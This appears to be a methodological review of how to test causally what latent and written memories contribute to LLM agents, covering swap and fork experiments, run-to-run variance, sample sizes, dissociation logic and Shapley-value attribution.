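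It's less clear how much of the improvement depends on choosing experience that fits the task. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B scored 39.55% without memory, 49.25% with Mass-Mean's fixed vector and 56.72% with NPM. Using the same vector for every task therefore achieved more than half of NPM's gain, perhaps because the vector discouraged general mistakes such as repeating an action. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 tasks. If that was the size, Qwen3-8B solved 23 more tasks with NPM than without memory, but only ten more than with Mass-Mean, a difference small enough that chance could explain it.

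The fixed-vector methods also differ from NPM in how they compute the vector, and perhaps in how they set its strength. CAA lowered all three averages, which could mean its vector was too strong. Zhao and colleagues report no test with a random vector or one from an unrelated task. The unrelated vector is the more important control because it would keep NPM's procedure and change only the experience. If it worked as well as the matching vector, the agent would be benefiting from general advice about how to behave, not from remembering a similar task.

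### How a swap test on MemGen would work

MemGen's latent sequences enter the input as separate blocks, so they are easy to exchange between runs. Researchers have already run the written version of this test. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), agents succeeded less often when their saved files came from a different task. For latent memory, the procedure could look like this:

1. Run the trained agent on new TriviaQA questions. Save every latent sequence, its cluster and the stage at which it occurred, such as before the first thought, before a search query or before the answer.
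2. Restart each run just before one of its recalls, and insert a sequence of the same length from another question at the same stage. Then let the agent continue, with the weaver and trigger working normally.
3. Repeat this with a donor from the same cluster, a donor from a different cluster, the average sequence for that stage, and no sequence at all.
4. Put the original sequence back in as a check. With the same random seed, this should reproduce the original run exactly.
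5. Repeat the whole test with a swap at every recall, because the next normal memory may make up for a single wrong one.

Annotators who don't know the condition would mark which of the eight error types occur and whether the agent's next search query is about the donor's question.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Deletion hurts, but any donor works as well as the original | The memories act like a general prompt, and their content needn't match the question |
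| Donors from the same cluster work, while donors from another cluster cause the errors predicted for the missing one | The clusters do different jobs, as Zhang, Fu and Yan propose |
| All donors hurt, and the agent starts searching for the donor's topic | The memories carry information about the question, and the agent follows it |
| All donors hurt more than deletion, with no shift toward the donor's topic | A wrong memory disturbs the agent, which reveals little about what the right one contributes |
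| Neither deletion nor any donor has an effect | The agent doesn't need that memory, or something else makes up for it |

Researchers would have to check that the swap changed the content before concluding that content doesn't matter. Some of MemGen's opening memories decode to nearly the same string, so a swap might replace a sequence with a near copy. Reporting the distance between each donor sequence and the original would reveal this. A stronger test would use the donors that differ most from the original.

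Comparing clusters at the same stage may not always be possible. If every sequence before the first thought belongs to one cluster, a donor from another cluster has to come from a later stage, so the test can't separate the effect of the cluster from the effect of timing.

The test would need several hundred questions. Suppose swapping turns 10% of runs from success to failure and 5% from failure to success, a net loss of five percentage points. Detecting that loss with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 470 paired runs. Detecting changes in rare errors, such as badly formed tool calls, would take more.

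In MemGen's published results, the memories add about 25 points to accuracy with the SFT weaver on Qwen3-8B. If swapping every memory lowered accuracy by 5 points, about 80% of that gain would remain without memories that match the question. Researchers could then train a fixed set of latent tokens, the same for every question, and insert it wherever the trigger activates. As in Oh and colleagues' constant-input experiment, the difference in accuracy between MemGen and this version would measure how much the agent gains from memories that vary with its situation.

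## Measuring the effect on an agent's whole run

Most of the experiments described so far measured one answer, or a single token of it. Over a whole run, an agent that loses a note at step 3 may open a different file, save a different lesson and finish ten steps later than it would have with the note. If it fails, the cause is partly the missing information and partly the later effects of acting differently.

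The strongest experiments on whole runs have changed written memory, which is easier to search and rewrite than latent memory. These experiments are good templates for testing latent memory, but they don't show what latent memory does.

### One step or the whole run

Suppose a coding agent has a note that names the file containing a bug. With the note, it always opens the right file next and always fixes the bug. Without it, the agent opens the right file 40% of the time and otherwise starts searching, and five in six searches succeed before the run ends. Deleting the note then has two very different effects:

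effect at the step = P(right action | do(remove the note), same history) − P(right action | same history) = 0.4 − 1 = −0.6

effect on the run = E[Y | do(remove the note)] − E[Y] = (0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6) − 1 = −0.1

The effect on the whole run is smaller than the effect on a single step because the agent usually recovers. But small effects can accumulate over many steps. If a note prevents an irreversible mistake that the agent would otherwise make with probability 0.05 at each of 20 steps, removing the note for the whole run lowers the success rate by 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percentage points.

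The effect also depends on how long the agent is allowed to run. If a tighter limit lets only half of the searches succeed, deleting the bug note lowers the success rate by 30 points instead of 10. Every condition therefore needs the same limits on steps and tokens, and it helps to report how many steps the successful runs took. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, 35 of the agent's 94 failures on coding tasks came from reaching the 40-action limit without submitting a solution.

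To measure the effect at each step without the knock-on effects, an experimenter can replay a recorded run. At every step, the agent proposes its next action with and without the memory, but the replay always continues with the recorded action. The step effects can't simply be added up to give the effect on the run, because a different action could have led to situations that the recording doesn't contain. (The token-level effects that Mao and colleagues measured were a poor guide to fact recall in full runs.)

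Some methods measure only the effect on a single answer. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, has a model answer each question without a memory, with it, and with an altered version of it. The method keeps the memory if the score with it is higher than the score without it and at least as high as the score with the altered version. A memory that loses its whole benefit when altered still meets the second condition, so the condition is closer to a swap test than to a check that the benefit survives alteration, which is how Srivastava presents it. The method needs the correct answer for scoring, and its benchmark of 87 questions has no later actions for a memory to affect.

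### Forking a run

Researchers can fork a run to measure what a memory contributes from a given moment onward. They pause the agent, save its complete state (files, environment, conversation, random-number generator and remaining budget), and make several copies. They change the memory in some, leave it intact in another, and let each continue. All copies share the same past, so any difference between them arises after the fork.

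*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* used this design on a 4-billion-parameter model trained to keep notes in files. When a run grows too long, the system clears the conversation, and the agent must continue from its notes. The researchers forked each run into three copies just after the first such reset, if the agent had already saved notes. One copy kept its notes, one had the same files, emptied, and one received notes of similar length from another task in the same environment.

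Average success fell by 14.1 points when the files were blank and by 11.5 points when they held another task's notes. The largest loss from blank files was 29.4 points, in a shopping environment where later purchases depend on earlier ones. The largest loss from another task's notes was 16.7 points, on questions that required searching for evidence, so in the shopping environment these notes reduced success by at least 12.7 points less than blank files did. Perhaps notes from another shopping task still explained how to search for products and buy them. Because notes from the same environment preserve such general advice, swapping them mainly tests the effect of losing task-specific content, together with any harm from misleading details.

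The averages weight four environments equally, although some had fewer runs to fork. In the environment for building machine-learning models, resets occurred only 0.38 times per task on average, so at most about 49 of the 128 test tasks could provide a run to fork.

The researchers changed the notes only once, and the agent could write new ones afterwards. A shopping run had about five resets, so the agent had several chances to rebuild its memory. In a separate test, the researchers restricted the trained agent to one memory file for the whole run, and its shopping success fell from 97.1% to zero. The agent kept trying to write to the other files. A single change and a lasting restriction can therefore give very different estimates of how much an agent depends on its memory.

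### Chance differences between runs

Two copies of a run can end differently even when nobody changes anything. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and sampling setting, running each ten times on the same 500 software tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The variation remained even at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable token, because tiny numerical differences in the computation can change which token that is. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

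Giving the intact agent and the copy with the intervention the same random seed helps only until they produce different tokens. A second intact copy is a useful control because it shows how often outcomes change without any intervention.

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, a study of memory in simulated robots, separate two quantities. Let b be the share of pairs in which the intact run succeeds and the altered run fails, and c the share in which the reverse happens. Then

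net benefit of the memory = b − c

outcomes changed = b + c

The second quantity includes gains and losses that cancel out in the first. To judge whether the intervention caused them, we need to know how often two copies of the agent disagree when neither has been altered.

### How many paired runs are enough

The number of pairs needed to detect a net loss of b − c, with 80% probability and at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

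n = [1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) provides a realistic level of background variation, measured by running a coding agent without memory four times on the same 500 software tasks. Between two of these passes, an average of 18.1 tasks (3.6%) changed from success to failure, and as many changed from failure to success. If removing a memory adds five percentage points of losses, b rises to 8.6% and c stays at 3.6%. Detecting the drop then takes about 380 pairs, or 760 single-task runs.

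If the two conditions used separate sets of tasks, detecting a fall in success rate from 73% to 68% would take about 1,300 runs per condition. Pairing, which means running the same tasks in both conditions, needs fewer runs. The agent mostly succeeds on easy tasks and mostly fails on hard ones in both conditions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

The required number also depends heavily on background variation. The last row of the table uses a figure from Luo and colleagues, who found that replaying identical instructions to a robot changed about 27% of outcomes.

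| Outcomes that differ between two intact runs | b | c | Pairs needed to detect a 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | about 155 |
| 7.2% (coding agent) | 8.6% | 3.6% | about 380 |
| 27% (robot) | 18.5% | 13.5% | about 1,000 |

Repeating each task reduces the background noise, but new tasks usually add more information. Suppose removing a memory lowers the chance of success from 90% to 40% on one task in ten and has no effect on the others. With background variation like the coding agent's, one pair of runs on each of 100 tasks estimates the average loss with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Ten pairs per task reduce this to 1.8 points, while the same total number of runs spread over 1,000 tasks, with one pair each, reduces it to 1.1. Repetition can't correct for a sample with too many or too few tasks that need the memory. Confidence intervals should therefore treat the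 task as the unit, for instance by resampling whole tasks with all their runs.

### Erasing one piece of knowledge

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran a more selective experiment in *Is this machine playing?*. They placed 13 AI coding agents, called Eko agents, on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there without an assigned task and kept notes in text files. The researchers then chose three agents and erased every mention of one fact or technique from each agent's notes. They compared the edited and intact versions on four goals, with five one-hour runs per goal.

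| Agent | Knowledge erased | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock hard creates extra blocks | Five-block towers built fell from six to two |
| 7 | A false belief that blocks can't be stacked reliably by placing them | The tallest tower became taller |
| 1 | Throwing a block while jumping sends it higher | Landing a block on the island's highest point took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds, but the agent got more objects there when it could climb |

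Agent 2's result is convincing because its size is predictable. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers of five, so an agent that doesn't know how to make more should build two. Agent 2's scores on the other three goals did not change significantly, so editing the files is unlikely to have harmed the agent in general. The other two agents show that a memory can also hurt performance. Agent 1's throwing technique helped with one goal but apparently made the agent less likely to use a more reliable method on another.

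Five runs per version can reveal only large effects. For a significant result under the study's test, the difference must go the same way in at least 23 of the 25 pairs of an edited and an intact run. A moderate effect on agent 2's other goals could easily have been missed. The study also made 12 comparisons (three agents times four goals). The strictest common correction for that many would require a p-value of about 0.004, but even a perfect separation of five runs from five gives about 0.008. Erasing unrelated passages of the same length would test whether the editing itself has an effect.

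These experiments also measure the effect that remains after any relearning. Almost all the agents discovered the rock technique during their 30 hours, so an edited agent could in principle rediscover it during a test. A longer test would probably show a smaller effect.

### When the form of a memory helps more than its content

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of written memory in four agent systems: full records of past runs and short lessons drawn from them. When agents received both, removing the full records or replacing them with unrelated ones substantially lowered performance on most tasks. Altering or removing the short lessons usually made little difference.

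One of the systems, ReasoningBank, supplies only short lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but scrambling them, replacing them with irrelevant advice or filling the space with meaningless characters had little effect. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having some text in that part of the prompt. Similarly, in tests of latent reasoning tokens, deleting the tokens hurt performance more than changing their content.

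The result doesn't show that the agents ignored the lessons. Zhao and colleagues define faithful use as a change in behaviour when the memory changes, but they mainly compare success rates. An agent could follow a different plan after each alteration and still succeed equally often. Researchers could help settle this by counting the tasks that switched from success to failure and from failure to success, then comparing those counts with the same counts between two unaltered runs.

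ReasoningBank also adds new lessons as it works through the tasks. An altered lesson can therefore change one run, the lesson saved from that run, and the agent's behaviour on later tasks. To isolate the effect on one task, researchers would have to start every condition from the same saved memory. Letting the memories develop separately measures a longer-term effect, but the tasks are then no longer independent, so researchers would have to repeat the whole sequence.

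### Separating a decision from its execution

An agent can remember correctly and still fail for another reason. Luo and colleagues designed a robot task that scores memory separately from the rest of the task. The robot first sees which of two drawers contains an object. After several unrelated episodes, it has to choose between the closed drawers. Nothing in its current view shows which drawer holds the object, so it has to remember or guess.

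For each of 202 such chains of episodes, the researchers recorded one attempt at each drawer. They then looked up the result for whichever drawer was chosen in each condition, so random differences in movement couldn't favour one condition. The memory consisted of text records. A fixed procedure, not a language model, used these records to choose the drawer.

| Condition | Correct drawer (%) | Task success (%) |
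|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53.0 | 39.1 |
| Shuffled records | 51.5 | 38.6 |
| Full memory | 100.0 | 74.3 |

With full memory, the robot always chose the right drawer, so all its remaining failures were in movement. Shuffled records did no better than no memory, so the benefit came from the records' content. A researcher who saw only the 74.3% might have tried to improve a memory that was already perfect on this task.

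Luo and colleagues also tested robots that store learned vectors, which are closer to an agent's latent memory. In one task, a robot had to remember a colour. The researchers changed the stored vectors before a second attempt and compared 388 pairs of runs.

| Change to the stored vectors | Outcomes changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 |
| Smallest change the number format allows | 11.9 |
| Vectors from a record with the same colour | 13.1 |
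| Vectors from a record with a different colour | 14.2 |

The middle two rows show why the 14.2% is not strong evidence that the robot uses the remembered colour. Replacing the record with one of the same colour changed almost as many outcomes. Averaged over the two versions of the task, the difference was about one point, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 4.4. Even the tiny numerical change had a large effect. The procedure for inserting it may have contributed, and the exact copies can't rule this out because they didn't go through that procedure.

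Many of these changes also did not show up in the success rates, because gains and losses cancelled out. In the three-colour version, inserting a different colour changed 31 of 193 outcomes, 19 from success to failure and 12 from failure to success, so the success rate fell by only 3.6 points.

This doesn't show that vector memories lack usable facts. The robot saw the colour again on its second attempt, so it didn't need the memory, and its success rate was close to guessing. Some of the inserted vectors were also altered before they reached the robot's decision. A better test would combine these controls with a task that requires the memory, like the drawer task.

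### Success, types of failure and use at each step

Success rates measure what users usually care about, but they don't show how a memory helped or why it didn't. Labeling the types of failure can suggest which ability suffered. The labels need to be applied consistently by annotators and should allow several errors per run, unlike the single labels in the MemGen experiment. Researchers can get more detail by tracing each memory through the run and recording whether the agent acted on it and what happened next.

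Xu and colleagues built a method of this kind, MemUse, and applied it to 8,000 runs by a coding agent. The runs covered 500 software tasks and four configurations of three written memory systems. Success rates with memory ranged from 72.7% to 73.4%, compared with 73.0% without it. For each memory entry, a language model judged whether it was relevant, whether the agent already had the information, whether the agent acted on it, and whether that action helped.

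The judge found that the agent acted on 714 entries. Of these, 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference, and the effect of the other 213 was unclear. The same entry could have one effect on a step and another on the final result. Of the 383 runs with a helpful entry, 89 failed, and five of the 16 runs with a harmful entry succeeded. In one failed run, an entry helped the agent fix part of a bug, but the agent left another part unfixed.

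The average thus hides both help and harm, but harmful use was too rare to cancel out the help. Most of the help came on tasks where it couldn't change the result. Of the 383 runs with helpful entries, 260 were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four runs without memory. Another 79 were on tasks that it had never solved without memory, and 73 of those runs still failed. The other 44 were on tasks that it sometimes solved without memory. Even if memory had turned all 44 from failures into successes, the overall success rate would have risen by only about half a percentage point.

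Depending on the configuration, a run with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that a run without memory failed, and failed 15 to 21 that the run without memory solved. But two runs without memory also differed by about 18 tasks in each direction, so these changes look like ordinary variation. Without the second of those runs, a researcher could wrongly conclude that memory had many large effects in opposite directions.

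MemUse's labels describe apparent use, not causal effects, because it doesn't rerun a task without the entry to see whether the agent would have taken the same action anyway. The judge also saw the correct solution to each task, which could help it recognise useful steps but could also make them seem more important than they were. Researchers could test the labels by forking some runs just before a supposedly helpful entry appeared and removing only that entry. Sampling entries that the agent seemed to ignore would show what the judge missed.

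### Why retrieval logs may not reveal a memory's effect

Comparing ordinary runs in which the system retrieved a memory with runs in which it didn't would take less compute than intervening, but it can misestimate the memory's effect because the task affects both retrieval and success. Suppose a system retrieves a debugging note only for hard tasks, and the agent solves 40% of them with the note but would solve only 30% without it. The note helps, but if the agent solves 80% of the other tasks, the comparison makes the note look harmful.

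Adjusting for difficulty can't solve this if the system always retrieves the note for hard tasks, because the log then contains no hard task without it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, study the opposite gap, memories that the system never retrieves. They write the effect of keeping memory m in the store, for a given question, as

effect of storing m = P(system retrieves m) × effect of m once retrieved

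If the probability of retrieving a memory is zero, deleting that memory changes nothing, however useful it would have been in the prompt. Zero is then the correct effect of deletion under the current search method, but it doesn't measure the usefulness of the memory's content. A system that deletes memories with low estimated effects could discard valuable information that its search keeps missing.

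On LongMemEval, the search never retrieved 61 of the 113 memories (54%) needed to answer the questions, and on LoCoMo it missed 67% of the 359 needed memories. Randomly deleting memories from the LongMemEval store didn't help much, because 52.2% of the deletions left the retrieved text unchanged.

Behnam and Wang reserve a few places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories. Each memory's chance of selection is known and doesn't depend on the question, so comparing answers with and without the memory gives an unbiased estimate of its effect. On LongMemEval, this method ranked a needed memory above an unneeded one 66% of the time, compared with 54% for random deletion from the store.

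Even with random selection, estimates for individual memories can be very noisy. In one example, two places are filled at random from 32 candidate memories in each of 90 rounds, so each memory appears about five or six times. If each round either succeeded or failed, with a success rate near 50%, the standard error for one memory would be about 22 percentage points. A memory may also help with only a few questions, so its average effect is a poor guide to whether it will help with the next one.

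The method was tested on question answering, where each retrieval leads to one answer. In an agent's run, a randomly inserted memory can change later searches, and so which memories the agent sees next. Researchers would have to randomise at a chosen step and follow the run to its end, or randomise at several steps and account for the order of the selections.

MemGen already has some of the randomness this requires, because its trigger randomly selects whether to recall a memory. If researchers recorded the probability of each choice, they could compare runs with and without a recall at the first punctuation mark, weighting each run by the inverse of the probability of the choice made there. This would work only where the probability of recall is not too close to zero or one. The comparison would estimate the effect of receiving a memory at that point, but testing whether the memory's content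 matters would still require a swap.

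## From a selective loss to a functional role

Suppose researchers remove one group of latent memories from an agent, planning errors increase, and good controls confirm that the effect is real. They may want to call the group "planning memory", the name that Zhang, Fu and Yan gave one of MemGen's clusters. The argument for the name has three premises:

1. Removing the group raises planning errors.
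2. It raises planning errors more than other errors.
3. Removing other groups does not raise planning errors.

The conclusion is that the group's function is planning.

The first premise shows that the agent depends on the group in some way, but the label "planning error" doesn't identify the cause of the error. An agent may skip a step because it made a bad plan, lost track of a constraint in the question, or wrongly assumed that it had already done the step. Losing a memory that prevents any one of these mistakes would raise the number of planning errors.

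Whether the second premise holds can depend on how the increase in errors is measured. If planning errors rise from 20 to 30 per hundred runs and tool errors from 2 to 8, planning errors have the larger absolute increase, 10 against 6. But tool errors have quadrupled, while planning errors have grown by only half.

The third premise relies on finding no effect. Removing a group that contributes to planning can still show no effect, because other parts compensate or because the experiment has too few runs.

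The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from causal role. In their example, suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but finches with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that normally receive the region's signals, so the immediate loss doesn't show that the region produces the song.

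### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long used similar arguments to infer how the healthy mind is organised from the abilities patients lose after brain damage. In a single dissociation, damage impairs a patient's performance on one task but not on another. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern. In an agent, removing group A corresponds to the first patient's injury, and removing group B corresponds to the second's.

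*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the idea to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who asked in 1955 whether a function depends on one brain area and not on others, and whether that area serves this function and not others. The third premise answers the first question, and the second premise answers the second. The questions are different because a group could be the only one that planning depends on and still serve several other functions.

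Two patients with memory problems show why the reverse pattern matters. HM could repeat a short string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This didn't prove that the two kinds of memory were separate. In the dominant model of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so HM might have lost only the additional processes that long-term storage requires. The patient KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. This should have been impossible under the 1960s model, so researchers began to favor models in which information can enter long-term memory by another route.

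Differences in task difficulty can also produce a single dissociation. Suppose an agent has ten interchangeable latent memories and needs any eight to solve a planning task but only three to make a tool call. Removing four leaves six, which is enough for tool calls but not for planning. The four look like planning memories, although removing any other four would have had the same effect. In an agent, a matched random control would reveal this. Neuropsychologists can't assign brain injuries at random, so they look for a patient with the reverse pattern.

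The next table shows a double dissociation in an agent that normally solves 90% of both kinds of task.

| | Planning tasks solved (%) | Tool tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A removed | 50 | 85 |
| Group B removed | 85 | 50 |

A second set of results looks similar at first:

| | Planning tasks solved (%) | Tool tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A removed | 60 | 90 |
| Group B removed | 30 | 10 |

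Here too, the agent is better at tool tasks than at planning after one removal, and the reverse is true after the other. But a single shared memory could produce all four numbers. For example, removing A might delete 30% of that memory and removing B 60%, with planning worsening steadily as memory is lost and tool use holding up until more than half is gone, then collapsing.

Comparing the removals within each column distinguishes the two cases. In the first table, removing A harms planning more than removing B does, but harms tool use less. In the second, removing A harms both less. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, points out that different amounts of damage to one resource can't produce the pattern in the first table, as long as more damage never improves performance. This matters for agents because clusters often differ in size.

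A crossed pattern still has several possible explanations. Both tasks might use both groups but depend on them to different degrees, or there may be no distinct units at all. For example, two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field show a double dissociation, but this doesn't mean that each part of the field has its own module. Davies therefore treats a double dissociation as evidence that can favour one theory over another, not as proof of separate modules.

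### Plaut's network and the replies to it

In 1995 Plaut reported a double dissociation in an artificial network without a separate module for each ability. The network had learned to read 40 words by converting spelling into meaning and meaning into sound. Bullinaria (2005) explains the result in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made more use of a set of "clean-up" units that helped the network settle on the exact meaning. Abstract words relied more on the direct connections from spelling.

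Removing connections from the spelling units therefore mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Two real patients differ in a similar way. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly, and the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. Both sets of connections helped to process both kinds of word, although someone who saw only the network's errors might have inferred a separate module for each kind.

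Agents could show the same pattern. One cluster of latent memories might carry broad context and another fine detail. If planning depends more on context and tool calls depend more on detail, removing each cluster separately would produce a double dissociation, even though neither cluster is specific to planning or tool calls.

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sites contribute differently, so some researchers would call them modules and others would not. He suggests avoiding the word and describing what the network does.

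He also warns that in small networks a single unit can act like a module. In his simulations with 30 hidden units, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total because others cancelled them, but this was rare with 100 hidden units. In earlier work, Bullinaria and Chater found that apparent double dissociations from damage to small networks became single dissociations as network size increased.

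*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) tested a simpler design with no hidden layer. The researchers trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and deleted between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies showed the opposite. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed only concrete words disproportionately.

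The first result is weaker than it sounds because a copy counted as selectively impaired however small the difference between the two kinds of word. Among 100 randomly damaged copies, some will do worse on one kind and some on the other by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes the apparent double dissociations in another network as the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who removes many random parts of an agent's memory and reports the two most contrasting results would be making the same mistake. A convincing double dissociation should appear in the average over repeated removals.

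Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal cognitive structure. He thinks researchers have to judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

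Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each needed for some games but not others. Some were needed for only one game, so by the logic of lesion studies one might call them "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and aren't specific to any game. Even if Donkey Kong is the only one of these three games that needs a particular transistor, a fourth game may well need it too.

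The loss itself is unambiguous here, unlike in the examples involving task difficulty, because the simulation is deterministic and the game either starts or doesn't. The error comes from naming a part after the behaviour that needs it. If most planning questions in a benchmark involve comparing dates, a memory that helps an agent compare dates will look like planning memory. To distinguish the two, researchers could test planning tasks without dates and date comparisons that require no planning. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that they would have learned more from their removals if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

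### Removing two groups together

Single removals can't show how groups work together. Let Y(A) be the success rate without group A, Y(B) the rate without group B, Y(A, B) the rate without both, and Y(∅) the rate with nothing removed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures the interaction between the two groups as

I(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

For two groups, this equals the growth that Gong and colleagues use to find backups. A positive value means that each group matters more once the other is missing, and a negative value that it matters less. In the table, the agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, and removing both groups always lowers this to 50%.

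| What the groups contain | Y(A) | Y(B) | Y(A, B) | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same plan | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| A plan and a marker for the current step, each useless alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Advice for two different kinds of task | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |

Removing one item at a time would suggest that the two copies of the plan do nothing, and that the plan and the marker each account for the whole 30 points. If removing either of two clusters harms planning, as with MemGen's clusters 1 and 2, removing both would help show whether they work together or contribute separately.

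The formula assumes that independent effects add up, which isn't always true of success rates. Suppose an agent always succeeds with groups A and B intact, and removing each one independently causes a fifth of runs to fail. Success is then 0.80 with one group removed and 0.64 with both removed, so I(A, B) is −0.04 even though the groups don't interact. A small value of I(A, B) is therefore weak evidence of an interaction.

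Real models show large interactions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified a community of connected attention heads from the model's weights alone. Ablating the whole community did far more damage than the separate effects of its parts added together. Gong and colleagues provide a useful control for such results. When they ablated the same number of random heads in GPT-2 small as in their group of main and backup heads, the joint effect was close to the sum of the individual ones.

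Two parts can also be redundant in some cases and depend on each other in others, so a single interaction score may hide both effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scores the two effects separately. It found attention heads that seemed almost irrelevant when tested one at a time but contributed strongly in pairs.

### Dividing the credit among many groups

With more than two groups, researchers can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared reward. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* applies it to removals by treating the parts of a system as players. Let v(S) be the performance with only the groups in S intact, measured relative to performance with every group removed. The Shapley value of group i is

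φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of groups and the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. Equivalently, imagine starting with no memory and adding the groups back one by one. The Shapley value is the average improvement when group i arrives, taken over all possible orders.

Suppose groups A and B contain the same password and group C contains instructions for using the login tool. The agent succeeds only if it has C and at least one copy of the password. Of the six orders in which the groups can be added, the agent starts to succeed when C is added in four, when A is added in one, and when B is added in one. The values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. Removing one group at a time would give all the credit to C and none to A or B.

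The number of runs grows quickly, because n groups can be present or absent in 2ⁿ combinations. Four groups need 16 conditions and ten need 1,024. Detecting a five-point drop with a coding agent takes roughly 380 runs per condition, which adds up to 6,080 runs for four groups and almost 390,000 for ten. Researchers can sample some of the orders instead, but the estimate is then less precise. Many of the conditions also leave the agent with very little memory, which makes off-distribution states more likely.

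Single removals and Shapley values can rank the importance of a network's parts differently. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* compared the two methods in a game-playing network and found substantially different rankings. In one pair of connections, removing one impaired the network, but removing both restored its performance. A connection like the first may contribute by counteracting the second, in which case it would be wrong to name it after the ability lost when it is removed.

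Researchers could calculate one set of Shapley values for planning errors and another for tool errors. This would show how much each group affects each kind of error, but not how the group prevents it.

### Why several explanations can fit the same results

An agent might put mugs away in three steps, always in the same order: find the mug, wash it, shelve it. Its latent memory could store either the next step or the last step completed, which the rest of the model uses to work out what to do next. Removing the memory doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the agent may repeat or skip a step under either one, and annotators will record a planning failure. Swapping in a memory from a run in which the agent has just washed the mug doesn't distinguish them either, because the agent will shelve the mug in both cases.

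The explanations make different predictions only when the order of steps can vary. Suppose clean mugs don't need washing, and the researchers take the memory from a run in which the agent has just found a clean mug and insert it into a run in which it has just found a dirty one. If the memory stores the next step, the agent will shelve the dirty mug, which would support the name "planning memory". If it stores the last completed step, the agent will see that the mug is dirty and wash it, which would suggest that the memory is a record of progress, closer to working memory.

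Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* for a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In another example, a model refuses harmful requests. If changing its internal activity changes the refusals, the experiment supports the claim that this activity affects refusals under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts.

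In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of how a tiny network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 parts of it that could each do the whole task alone. On average, each part had about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical operations.

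Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Networks trained on several tasks at once (up to four) had fewer explanations, so language models may also have fewer because they do such a wide range of things. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem goes away.

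An engineer who wants to prevent planning failures may only need to know that deleting a certain group of representations causes them, but a supervisor who wants to read an agent's plans from its memory has to know whether that group stores plans or a record of progress.

One way to make an explanation more precise is to write it as an algorithm and then, for each variable, swap the part of the hidden state that supposedly represents it. If the output consistently changes as the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network. The test needs an alignment map, a function that translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables.

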